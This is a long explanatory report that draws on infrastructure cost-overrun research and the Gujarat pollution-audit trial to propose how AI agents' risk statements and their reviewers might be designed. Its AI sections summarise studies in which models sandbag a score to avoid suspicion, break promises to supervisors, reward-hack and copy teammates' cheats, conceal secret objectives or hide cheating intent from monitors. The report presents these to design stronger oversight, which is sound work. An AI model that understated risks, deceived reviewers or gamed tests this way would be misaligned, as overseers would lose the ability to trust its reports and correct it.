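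Flyvbjerg and colleagues reasoned by elimination. If poor data or bad luck had caused the errors, about half the estimates should have been too high, and the errors should have shrunk as methods improved. They found no trend in the errors over 70 years, whether they sorted the projects by year of decision (known for 111) or year of completion (known for 246). They also thought optimism was an unlikely cause, because a whole profession would have had to go decades without learning from the same mistake.

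The remaining explanation was deliberate understatement. Engineers, contractors and cities competing for federal grants all gain when a project goes ahead, while forecasters seldom suffer for being too optimistic. For direct evidence of intent, Flyvbjerg and colleagues relied on Martin Wachs's interviews with American officials, consultants and planners. Several told Wachs they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered the cost forecast and raised the passenger forecast for a project that a local politician wanted. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim final proof.

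Their process of elimination does not rule out a selection effect. If governments tend to fund the projects that look cheapest, the same effect that can distort audits of approved projects will produce overruns even when every estimate is honest. These overruns would recur in every decade unless estimates became more precise.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that roads run over budget less than railways because American states receive most highway money by formula, so they have less to gain from a low estimate. But formula funding also gives a government less reason to pick the projects that look cheapest, so the difference could come from either shaded estimates or the way projects are selected.

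### What the critics dispute

In the best-known attack, *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) called the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy. They also objected to using the estimate made at the decision to build as the baseline, because it is early and rough, and preferred the budget at contract signing.

Dutch data show how much the choice of baseline can matter. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that estimated costs rose by an average of 19.7% between the decision to build and the start of construction, and that final costs then came in 4.5% below the revised estimate. Someone who measured only from the start of construction would conclude that Dutch projects slightly underspend.

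Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract budget is right for judging contractors, but politicians had the earlier figure when they decided. They added that Love's own earlier study had measured 58 Australian projects against the contract budget, and 55 still overran.

Intent is harder to judge when a project's scope changes. Planners of the Blue Line, a light railway in Los Angeles, added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, so the finished railway was not the one they had first costed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had argued in 2002 that promoters often leave out such items until a project is safe from cancellation, a practice known as "salami tactics". They also argued that forecasters know from experience to expect some costly changes, even if they can't say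 which. This is a good reason to include an allowance for changes, but leaving one out does not prove an intention to deceive.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues had already conceded the critics' point that their sample was unrepresentative. They had data on 343 projects and excluded 85 because the data were poor. They expected the true overruns to be larger, since managers with bad results have reason to withhold their figures. Their later datasets, of up to 2,062 projects, gave similar results. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, nevertheless maintained that the findings rested on "methodological artifacts". More data would not remove the selection effect, because a project that is never approved has no actual cost to compare with its forecast.

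The more recent review *Reference class forecasting* has authors from both camps, including Chantal Cantarelli, who helped write the 2018 reply, and Jeffrey Pinto, who has published with Love and Ika. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues call the science "far from settled" and cite work that attributes overruns to both bias and error. There is strong evidence that estimates were too low but much weaker evidence that deceit was the main reason, although Wachs's interviews show that some planners did deceive.

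### Do proponents understate environmental harm?

All these figures are for construction costs, and there is much less evidence on deliberately understated environmental harm. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe how a promoter could ignore environmental and safety concerns at first, because the project is then more likely to survive, and deal with them later. They did not measure how often this occurs. When it does, some of the neglected harm will eventually appear as a cost overrun, because reducing it means paying for additions such as noise barriers.

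Audits of environmental predictions find that assessors often get the size of an effect wrong, but in both directions, which looks more like honest error than shading. The forecasts for mines in British Columbia mostly erred in favour of approval, but they concerned jobs and taxes. The Chinese prosecutions prove that some assessors falsify reports, but they don't show how far off a typical forecast of harm is.

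Vague wording may also make understatement unnecessary. A proponent who can write "no significant effect is expected" does not need to understate a number. An agent that must enter a probability cannot rely on vague wording, so requiring one could increase the temptation to understate.

### Replacing the estimate with a record

Reference-class forecasting tries to correct low estimates without establishing why they are low. It comes from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that planners focus on the details of their own plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. The forecaster picks a class of comparable past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution.

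Suppose a city expects a tram line to cost $100 million, and that half of similar lines overran by less than 40% and 80% by less than 60%. The city would budget $140 million if it accepted an even chance of going over budget, or $160 million if it wanted an 80% chance of staying within it.

The method was first used in practice for a tram line in Edinburgh, according to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management*. Britain made it compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (2021) examined 107 major projects in Britain and the United States, where the method had not caught on. The average British overrun fell from 38% to 5%. British projects exceeded their target probability of finishing within budget by 12%, while American projects fell short of theirs by 17%.

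The 38% is less certain than the later figure. It comes from a 2002 Treasury review, and the government no longer has the project records behind it, so Park could not check that the two groups contained similar projects. A smaller overrun also doesn't mean the projects became cheaper, because the method raises the budget, and managers with a larger contingency fund may spend it.

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found that the method usually beat conventional forecasts. In one study of Turkish buildings, it was the most accurate early in a project, but statistical models did better once the design was complete. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt it, because the existing estimates were fairly accurate.

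Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether the method works against deceit. Kahneman told Park that it should work if an independent agency makes the comparison, because the new promoter's bias doesn't affect past results. Flyvbjerg saw little potential for it where politics was the main cause of low estimates. Park's results support Kahneman's view only if the earlier British overruns came largely from deceit, which nobody has established. A promoter who knows that officials will add 40% can lower the initial estimate to compensate. An AI agent could do the same, so the record of past results should replace its estimate altogether.

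### Where an agent's motive could come from

Training can give agents a similar bias, even though they have no careers to protect. Many agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Suppose a low risk estimate lets an agent avoid review, and the agent finishes 95% of its tasks when it avoids review but 80% when a reviewer steps in. Attempts with low estimates will then earn higher scores on average, and training will make such estimates more common. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the agent has no plan to deceive anyone.

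If an agent is trained on reviewers' approval and reviewers prefer short, confident statements, it can learn to write those however risky the proposed action is. It can also learn which figures reviewers find believable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report on a model that gained unauthorised access to the answers to a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

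Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether such training makes models follow their grader even against the wishes of users or developers. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, taken from different stages of one training run. For each test, they made two copies of a version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.

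Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a programming task. The rate of broken promises depended on what the copy had learned about the grader:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promises at a rate close to 87% before it saw any of the documents, and it largely stopped when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In a second test, the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, and the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

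A broader test used harmless choices of programming style. Across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence generally grew during training, while the outcomes of conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

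These experiments are relevant to impact statements because a promise about a tool resembles an entry in the action field, and a reviewer's role is much like a grader's. But Højmark and colleagues did not ask the models to forecast harm. They used mostly short programming tasks, and the evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run. The versions they tested also lacked the safety training that models receive before companies release them.

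An operator can make the same comparison without retraining the agent. Just before the agent files, the operator could make two copies of it, tell one that a forecast above 1% will trigger a review, and tell the other that the figure is only for the records. Optimism should affect both copies equally, so if the first gives lower figures across many actions, that is evidence of shading. Equal figures would not prove honesty, because a model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs through training partly for this reason, and they give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a trap.

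### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent can also pick up bad habits from other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code that merely produced the answer the test expected.

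When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid found that the cause was one sentence telling the teams that any code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

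When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented copying. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the rejected work still cheated. The record they saw included a method that passed the test as well as the reviewer's verdict.

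Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In one set of teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two warnings. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. The effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

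Vaid studied programming, so these rates do not tell us how often agents would copy a low forecast. But the experiments suggest caution about two convenient practices. An operator might tell its agents that actions below a certain expected loss need no review, which resembles the sentence about accepted code. It might also give them a library of approved statements as examples. If one of those contains a shaded figure that avoided review, later agents can learn from it to shade their own. The operator could avoid both problems by keeping the threshold inside its software and giving agents past outcomes instead of past statements.

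### Rewarding honest reports separately

A developer can try to remove the motive by scoring the report separately from the task. An agent that cheats and admits it would lose marks for the cheating but earn full marks for the admission, so it would gain nothing by hiding what it did. OpenAI has worked on this idea, which it calls "confessions".

An agent's own account often includes the facts a reviewer needs but presents them misleadingly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts. In 291 of 681 runs where an agent cheated (43%), its write-up described the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. A reviewer who knew the subject might have caught the problem, but one who relied on the agent's conclusion would have approved the work.

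Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried ordinary training on examples instead of a separate reward. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answered a school-level question, correctly or incorrectly, and then truthfully told the user whether the answer was right. They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret objective. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more.

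The model had instructions to keep the objective secret. Without the extra training, it always denied having one. With the training, its answers showed almost perfectly whether it had a secret objective, scoring 0.98 on a measure where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. Questions about whether it had done anything harmful worked less well.

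The training did not stop the model from pursuing its secret objective. The objectives also came from written instructions, which are easier to report than a habit the model acquired in training. An agent that has learned to write 0.05% may not have a more accurate figure to report.

Honesty is also harder to reward when the statement comes before the act. An admission afterwards cannot undo a finished task, so the reward for honesty can stay separate from the reward for finishing. But an honest forecast may lead the reviewer to refuse the action, and the agent then loses the reward for finishing. To avoid this, the developer has to give the agent as much credit for a justified refusal as for a completed task. An agent could then collect easy credit by proposing actions that a reviewer is certain to refuse, so the credit should depend on whether the proposal was reasonable.

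### When understating pays

Understating a risk is profitable if the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If avoiding a review is worth $30, the penalty needed to deter this must exceed $3,000 when the chance of detection is 1%, but only $150 when it is 20%.

A single bad outcome rarely proves that a forecast was shaded, because even a risk of 0.05% sometimes leads to harm. A batch of outcomes gives better evidence. Suppose an agent states a 0.05% risk for each of 100 independent deletions when the true risk is 2%. The chance that two or more cause harm is about 60%, compared with about one in 800 if the stated risk were correct. An operator who penalizes every batch with two or more harms would therefore catch most batches with this degree of understatement. Avoiding 100 reviews is worth $3,000, so a penalty just above $5,000 per batch would remove the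 expected gain.

This check cannot show whether a forecast was shaded or overconfident. The difference matters if the operator wants to assign blame, but in either case the operator should stop relying on the agent's figures.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues wanted financial, professional or even criminal penalties for forecasters who repeatedly make foreseeable errors. Software has no money or professional licence to lose, so an operator has to use other means:

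- **Lost permissions.** The operator can send every action by the agent to review, or take away its power to delete. This prevents further damage even if the agent is indifferent to it. It deters understatement only if training has made the agent's choices sensitive to such losses.
- **Retraining.** A developer can lower the reward for forecasts that prove too low, which changes the model itself. But training against visible signs of misconduct can teach concealment. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models under strong training pressure kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their written reasoning.
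- **A charge on the operator.** A regulator or customer can charge the company that deployed the agent, and a company can charge the responsible team. People do respond to money, and they choose the model, its instructions and the review threshold.

A very large penalty for understatement alone would encourage overstatement. An agent penalized heavily for every low forecast, and not at all for a high one, does best by forecasting 50% for everything, and reviewers would then have to read every statement. The penalty should come from a scoring rule that also penalizes needless alarms.

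### A reference class for the storage volumes

The agent in the earlier example estimated a 2% chance that each of its 40 volumes was in use. The operator can replace that figure with one from its execution logs. The operator's software first has to define the class of past cases to count, for instance all volumes that agents proposed to delete after 90 days without access. The agent should not choose the class itself, because it could pick one with an unusually good record.

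The software then checks whether anyone needed each volume in the following year, by looking for requests to restore deleted data or, if a reviewer refused the deletion, for someone opening the volume. Without the refusals, the class would probably leave out some of the riskiest proposed deletions.

Suppose the logs contain 600 such volumes from 30 clean-up jobs, and that 10 of the 40 new volumes belong to the finance department. All these figures are invented.

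| Owner | Past volumes | Still in use | Rate | Volumes in the new job | Expected to be in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 60 | 9 | 15% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Other departments | 540 | 9 | 1.7% | 30 | 0.5 |
| All | 600 | 18 | 3% | 40 | 2.0 |

At $5,000 for each live volume, the expected loss is $10,000, but the agent forecast $4,000. Applying the overall rate of 3% to all 40 volumes would give $6,000, which is too low because the new job has an unusually large share of finance volumes.

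A narrower class is more relevant but contains less evidence. If all nine live finance volumes belonged to one archive, the 15% comes from a single event, and the true rate could be much lower or higher. The software should therefore also count whole jobs. In these logs, 24 of the 30 jobs had no live volumes, five had one or two, and one had nine. The job with nine is the most useful to a reviewer because it shows that live volumes can come in groups. The agent assumed they would not when it put the chance of losing at least one volume at 55%.

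The agent may have a good reason to think its volumes are safer than others in their class. But promoters of large projects tend to insist that their project is different, so the agent should have to support the claim with something the software can check. If it reports that the owners have confirmed in writing that they no longer need the data, the software can look up how often past volumes with such a confirmation turned out to be live. If only five past volumes had one, the reviewer should see that number next to the lower forecast.

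The class also needs regular updating. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* describes how Britain's transport officials have had to do this for their own adjustments. A company that moves its accounts to a new system may leave hundreds of finance volumes unused, and the old rate of 15% would then be too high. If no agent has taken a kind of action before, the logs contain no class for it. The statement should then report zero past cases, and the action should go to a reviewer whatever probability the agent has entered.

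## Who assesses, who pays and who checks the assessor

A record of past cases makes it easy to spot a forecast that understates impacts, but only if the reviewer wants to. In environmental practice, the party seeking approval usually pays for the assessment and often chooses who writes it.

### Who hires the consultant

NEPA makes the federal agency responsible for the statement, even if a private company wants the project. Under the 1978 regulations, the company could pay a consultant to write a full statement, but the agency had to choose the consultant, and the consultant had to declare that it had no financial or other interest in the outcome. In 2023 Congress told agencies to let companies prepare statements themselves under supervision. The agency must still evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for it.

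New York's State Environmental Quality Review Act lets the developer choose whether to prepare the draft statement, and developers who do so normally hire a consultant. The state or local agency in charge decides whether the draft is good enough for public comment and is responsible for the accuracy of the final version, whoever wrote it. Since 2023, both systems have allowed the developer's own consultant to write the statement, with review by an official as the main safeguard.

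The objection is that a consultant who reports serious harm may not get the next contract. Choosing the milder of two defensible assumptions at each step can be enough to avoid this without lying. India has the same arrangement, and *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) quotes a former environment minister's complaint that "the person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report".

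Michael Gerrard, who teaches environmental law at Columbia University, replies that a consultant close to the project can change it early. The consultant can persuade the designers to move a road away from a marsh, for example, while the change requires only a new drawing. An outsider who arrives after the design is finished can do little except describe the damage.

Gerrard's reply is a good reason to let the proponent's side write the draft, but not to let it choose the reviewer. An agent can likewise add safeguards to its plan before anyone else sees it, as long as someone else then checks whether those safeguards are enough.

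### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

The best evidence on how payment affects an assessor's honesty comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution and send its report to the factory and the state regulator.

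The rules already had several safeguards. Audit teams needed qualified members and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could revoke auditors' certificates for false reports.

The prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Duflo and colleagues found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. They estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their study, would cost around 40,000. Some auditors and plants said a report could be had for 10,000 to 15,000. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and hardly reviewed them. Industry groups then unsuccessfully asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator was not acting on them.

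### What the trial changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random for the new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
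- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. The researchers had raised the money for the study, so the plants did not pay.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

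Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
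| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as above the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the repeat readings found 59% above it. Auditors apparently chose figures that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. They also reported some very clean plants as just under the limit, probably because writing down such a figure was cheaper than measuring.

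Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one. The same firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

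### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution.

The size of the effect depends partly on a few plants that polluted heavily under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine. J-PAL, the research network to which all four researchers belong, reports a 28% reduction for air and water pollutants together in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, which obscures the weak result for air.

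The reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%. Accurate reports therefore mattered most to plants that expected a severe penalty. Similarly, if reviewers of an AI agent report honestly but nobody acts on moderate risks, its operator should expect reductions mainly in the most serious risks.

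The trial introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus. When the bonus began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so another change that year could have contributed to the rise.

Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work well alone. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor to lie if nobody repeated the readings. Repeat readings would deter little if plants still rehired lenient auditors, and random assignment would not help if the fee didn't cover the work. An operator who copied only the random assignment probably would not get Gujarat's results.

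The trial lasted two years, and in a longer one the people repeating the measurements might start to collude with the auditors. It also concerned existing pollution, which somebody can measure again ten days later. Nobody can check a forecast of a dam's effects that way. A reviewer of an agent's statement can check immediately whether anyone has opened a storage volume in the past 90 days, but must wait to learn whether anyone will need it next year.

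### What Gujarat and India did next

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now matches auditors with plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence the choice. The plants pay for the audits again, but the price is fixed and they can't choose a lenient auditor.

National rules followed ten years later, when India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the *Environment Audit Rules* in August 2025. The rules require random assignment of auditors and forbid them to audit a project if they wrote its environmental impact assessment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's roles, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Unless the guidelines settle this point, companies may again be able to choose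 their own auditors.

If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by two law students, argues that this replaces one opaque decision-maker with another. It also points out that the rules do not require anyone to publish the audit reports, so the public cannot easily see when an official has overruled an auditor.

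### A regulator too close to industry

An official's veto is useful only if the official is more independent than the auditor. Public employees can also become too close to the companies they supervise, as happened at the US Minerals Management Service, which approved the Deepwater Horizon well under a categorical exclusion. In the extreme form of this problem, called capture, a regulator serves the industry it should be checking.

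In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported on a programme that sold oil and gas the government had taken from companies in place of cash royalties. Between 2002 and 2006, nearly a third of the programme's staff had socialised with and accepted gifts from oil and gas companies it did business with. A second report, in May 2010, described inspectors in Louisiana who had accepted meals, hunting and fishing trips and tickets to sports events. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there. The acting inspector general was particularly worried about how easily inspectors moved between industry and government.

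Neither report dealt with the staff who reviewed BP's exploration plan, so these findings do not explain the exclusion, but they show that putting reviewers on the public payroll is not enough. The agency also had conflicting duties, since it leased the seabed to the companies whose safety it supervised and collected royalties from them. After the spill, the Interior Department divided these duties among separate bodies. A manager who must cut cloud costs and also approve an agent's deletions has a similar conflict on a smaller scale.

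### Who has the knowledge

An independent assessor still needs information from the company. Selbst (2021) observes in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that the firms building AI systems have the expertise and information an assessment requires. This is why a government would ask for an assessment, but it also leaves firms with discretion over how to carry it out. They will use that discretion under pressure to make profits and avoid legal liability.

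Selbst distinguishes two aims of an impact assessment. The first is to make a firm consider harm early and reduce it. He expects this to be difficult in the short term because firms have room to undermine the requirement. The second is to record decisions and tests so that policymakers can learn from them, and even partial compliance helps with this. He thinks assessments could also encourage a culture of accountability over time, which would reduce the need for enforcement.

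He thinks outside assessors do not solve the problem, because they are likely to depend on the industry for money and to need a reputation for being friendly to it. The market in Gujarat worked much like this before the trial. But the trial suggests that this dependence can be avoided, since choosing and paying the same firms differently removed most of the false reports.

Operators of agents can reduce a company's discretion more easily than Selbst's regulators can. A regulator examining a hiring algorithm may have to ask the firm which tests it ran and what it found. A company's reviewers can read the agent's execution log and access records directly, provided that the team running the agent does not control those records.

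Even an honest assessor with full access can measure the wrong thing. Metcalf, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, point out that people construct "impacts" to evaluate a system. These can come to differ from the harms the assessment should prevent. In their view, parties with unequal power contest what counts as an adequate assessment and when it takes place.

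Suppose an operator measures the impact of a deletion by the number of requests to restore files. These are easy to count, but the count misses a team that spends two weeks rebuilding its lost data without filing a request. If reviewers are scored on keeping restore requests low, they have no reason to look for such teams. A representative of the people affected should therefore help choose the measure, and the operator should occasionally ask those people what went wrong.

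### Five possible assessors for an agent

An agent always has some part in assessing its own action, because it has to write the statement. The operator must decide who else takes part. Each candidate has different knowledge and different reasons to approve:

| Assessor | What it knows | Interest in approval |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its plan and the files it has read | Training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks |
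| A second model from the same developer | The statement and any records the operator lets it read | The developer sells both models and may lose business if one often blocks the other |
| A rival developer's model | The same records, interpreted after different training | The rival may win customers by approving quickly, or gain from making its competitor look unsafe |
| The operator's staff | Unwritten facts, such as who still needs an old archive | They may share the agent's targets, but they also suffer if the data disappears |
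| An outside auditor | Failures at other companies, but little about this one | It wants the contract again next year |

The commercial interests in the table belong to companies and would affect a model only through how its developer trained or configured it. No experiment has yet shown that developers make reviewer models lenient to sell them. The risk is plausible because Gujarat's auditors had a similar incentive, but the size of any effect is unknown.

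A second model from the same developer is convenient and can still catch careless errors. Evidence is mixed on whether models prefer their own work, but even models from different developers often made the same wrong predictions about code, so a rival's model is less independent than it seems. The operator's staff may add more by answering one question about the archive than a third model would by rereading the same access records.

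No single candidate is good at everything, so the work can be divided. The agent can draft each statement, a separate model can check it, and staff can decide the serious cases. An outside auditor is too slow to approve deletions but can examine a sample of statements once a year, including some that the reviewers refused. The auditor can also check whether staff more readily approve actions that benefit their own team.

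### Random assignment and pooled payment for model reviewers

In an invented example, a company can choose among three reviewer models that wrongly approve 5%, 10% and 30% of harmful actions. A team in a hurry will tend to prefer the third because it causes the fewest delays. If the operator's software instead picks a model at random for each statement, the error rate falls from 30% to an average of 15%.

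If the operator already knew the error rates, it could do better by using the first model every time. Random assignment is more useful when the rates are uncertain or when an agent might learn a single reviewer's weaknesses. In either case, it is most important that the agent and its team do not choose the reviewer.

The operator must also stop an agent from getting a new reviewer by filing again. If reviewers wrongly approve a harmful action 15% of the time on average, and their errors are independent, a harmful action sent to five different reviewers has a 56% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.85^5). A resubmitted statement should go back to the reviewer that refused it, with the reason for the refusal. The software should recognise resubmissions by the objects the action would affect, because an agent can easily reword the text.

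When the assessor is a model, the equivalent of an auditor's fee is the price the operator pays for each review and the computing time it covers. Suppose reading a statement costs 2 cents and checking it against the access records costs another 40. A fixed price of 5 cents would cover the reading but not the check, much as the market price of an audit in Gujarat failed to cover the pollution measurements. The operator should pay enough to cover the check, and the same amount whether the model approves or refuses.

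That money should come from a central budget that the team running the agent doesn't control. If the operator charges teams for each statement, they can save money by filing fewer. The operator could instead charge them by the number of actions in their execution logs, which would be the same whether or not the agents filed.

At a company with 100 statements a day, Gujarat's 20% rate of repeat measurements would add only about an hour of daily staff time. The second reviewer should not see the first decision, and nothing in the model's input should reveal which statements staff will check.

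Operators can also plant statements with known faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An operator could write a statement calling a volume unused when the finance team opened it yesterday, and block the deletion whatever the reviewer decides. If a reviewing model approves 5 of 50 such statements, its estimated error rate is 10%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%.

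Paying a model a bonus would not make it more accurate, but the operator can send more statements to the models that detect the most planted faults without rejecting too many sound proposals. This gives their developers a commercial reason to improve them. If the operator trains its own reviewer, it can base the reward on the same results. It should not base the reward on how satisfied the agent's team is, because that would recreate the conflict of interest in the old Gujarat market, where plants chose and paid their own auditors.

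These measures address a reviewer's incentives, and in Gujarat that was enough because the auditors already knew how to measure pollution. If a model cannot recognise a valuable archive, having software choose it at random as the reviewer will not fix that. The planted faults would at least reveal the weakness, and the operator could then send archive deletions to its staff for review.

### Illinois leaves the choice with the developer

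Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. California and New York have similar safety laws but do not require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

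The developer will choose the auditor and pay for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. These rules prevent a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year. The Act doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client, whereas Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit and still produced false reports.

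| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | How the fee works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the trial | The plant | The plant | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average |
| The Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Flat at first, then partly based on accuracy |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant | Fixed |
| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Negotiated, but cannot depend on the result |

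AI developers may behave differently from Gujarat's textile plants, because there will be few of them, their audits will attract much more attention, and an auditor with other clients has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation can matter more in a concentrated market, but add that recent American history shows it is unreliable without oversight.

The auditor will check whether a developer has complied with the Act's safety requirements, one of which is to write and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer therefore has considerable discretion over the standard the auditor applies, as Selbst would expect. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must give the auditor access to the unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read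 them on site and may restrict copying or note-taking.

The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The Act does not provide for anyone to repeat part of the auditor's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. A column in the Chicago Tribune, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), argues that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist.

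Illinois already has part of a pooled payment system. The Act makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it, but that money does not pay the auditors. Legislators could extend the charge to cover audit fees and have the state assign auditors at random from a qualified list. But there are only a handful of developers and perhaps as few auditors, so conflicts of interest could leave very few auditors eligible.

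## Whether statements change what is done

An independent auditor can make a report more honest, but the report protects nothing unless somebody acts on it, and that person is often not the official who makes the decision. The law professor Michael Gerrard argued in 2009 that senior officials seldom read past the summary of an impact statement. In his view, the procedure mainly influences the people who have to write the statement.

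Gerrard described two effects on project teams. First, a team finds a legal obstacle early, such as a protected wetland on the planned route, and designs around it. Second, a full statement is burdensome to prepare, so if only one or two harms would make it necessary, the team has good reason to remove them and file something shorter. Both effects reduce the expected damage before any official reads the filing.

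### How often projects change

British evidence fits this account fairly well. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) reviewed studies of how assessments influence designs and decisions. One, by Wood and Jones, covered 40 British planning decisions. About two-thirds of the projects changed during the assessment. In 31% of cases the developer made changes only before publishing the statement, in 16% only after submitting it, and in 21% apparently at both stages.

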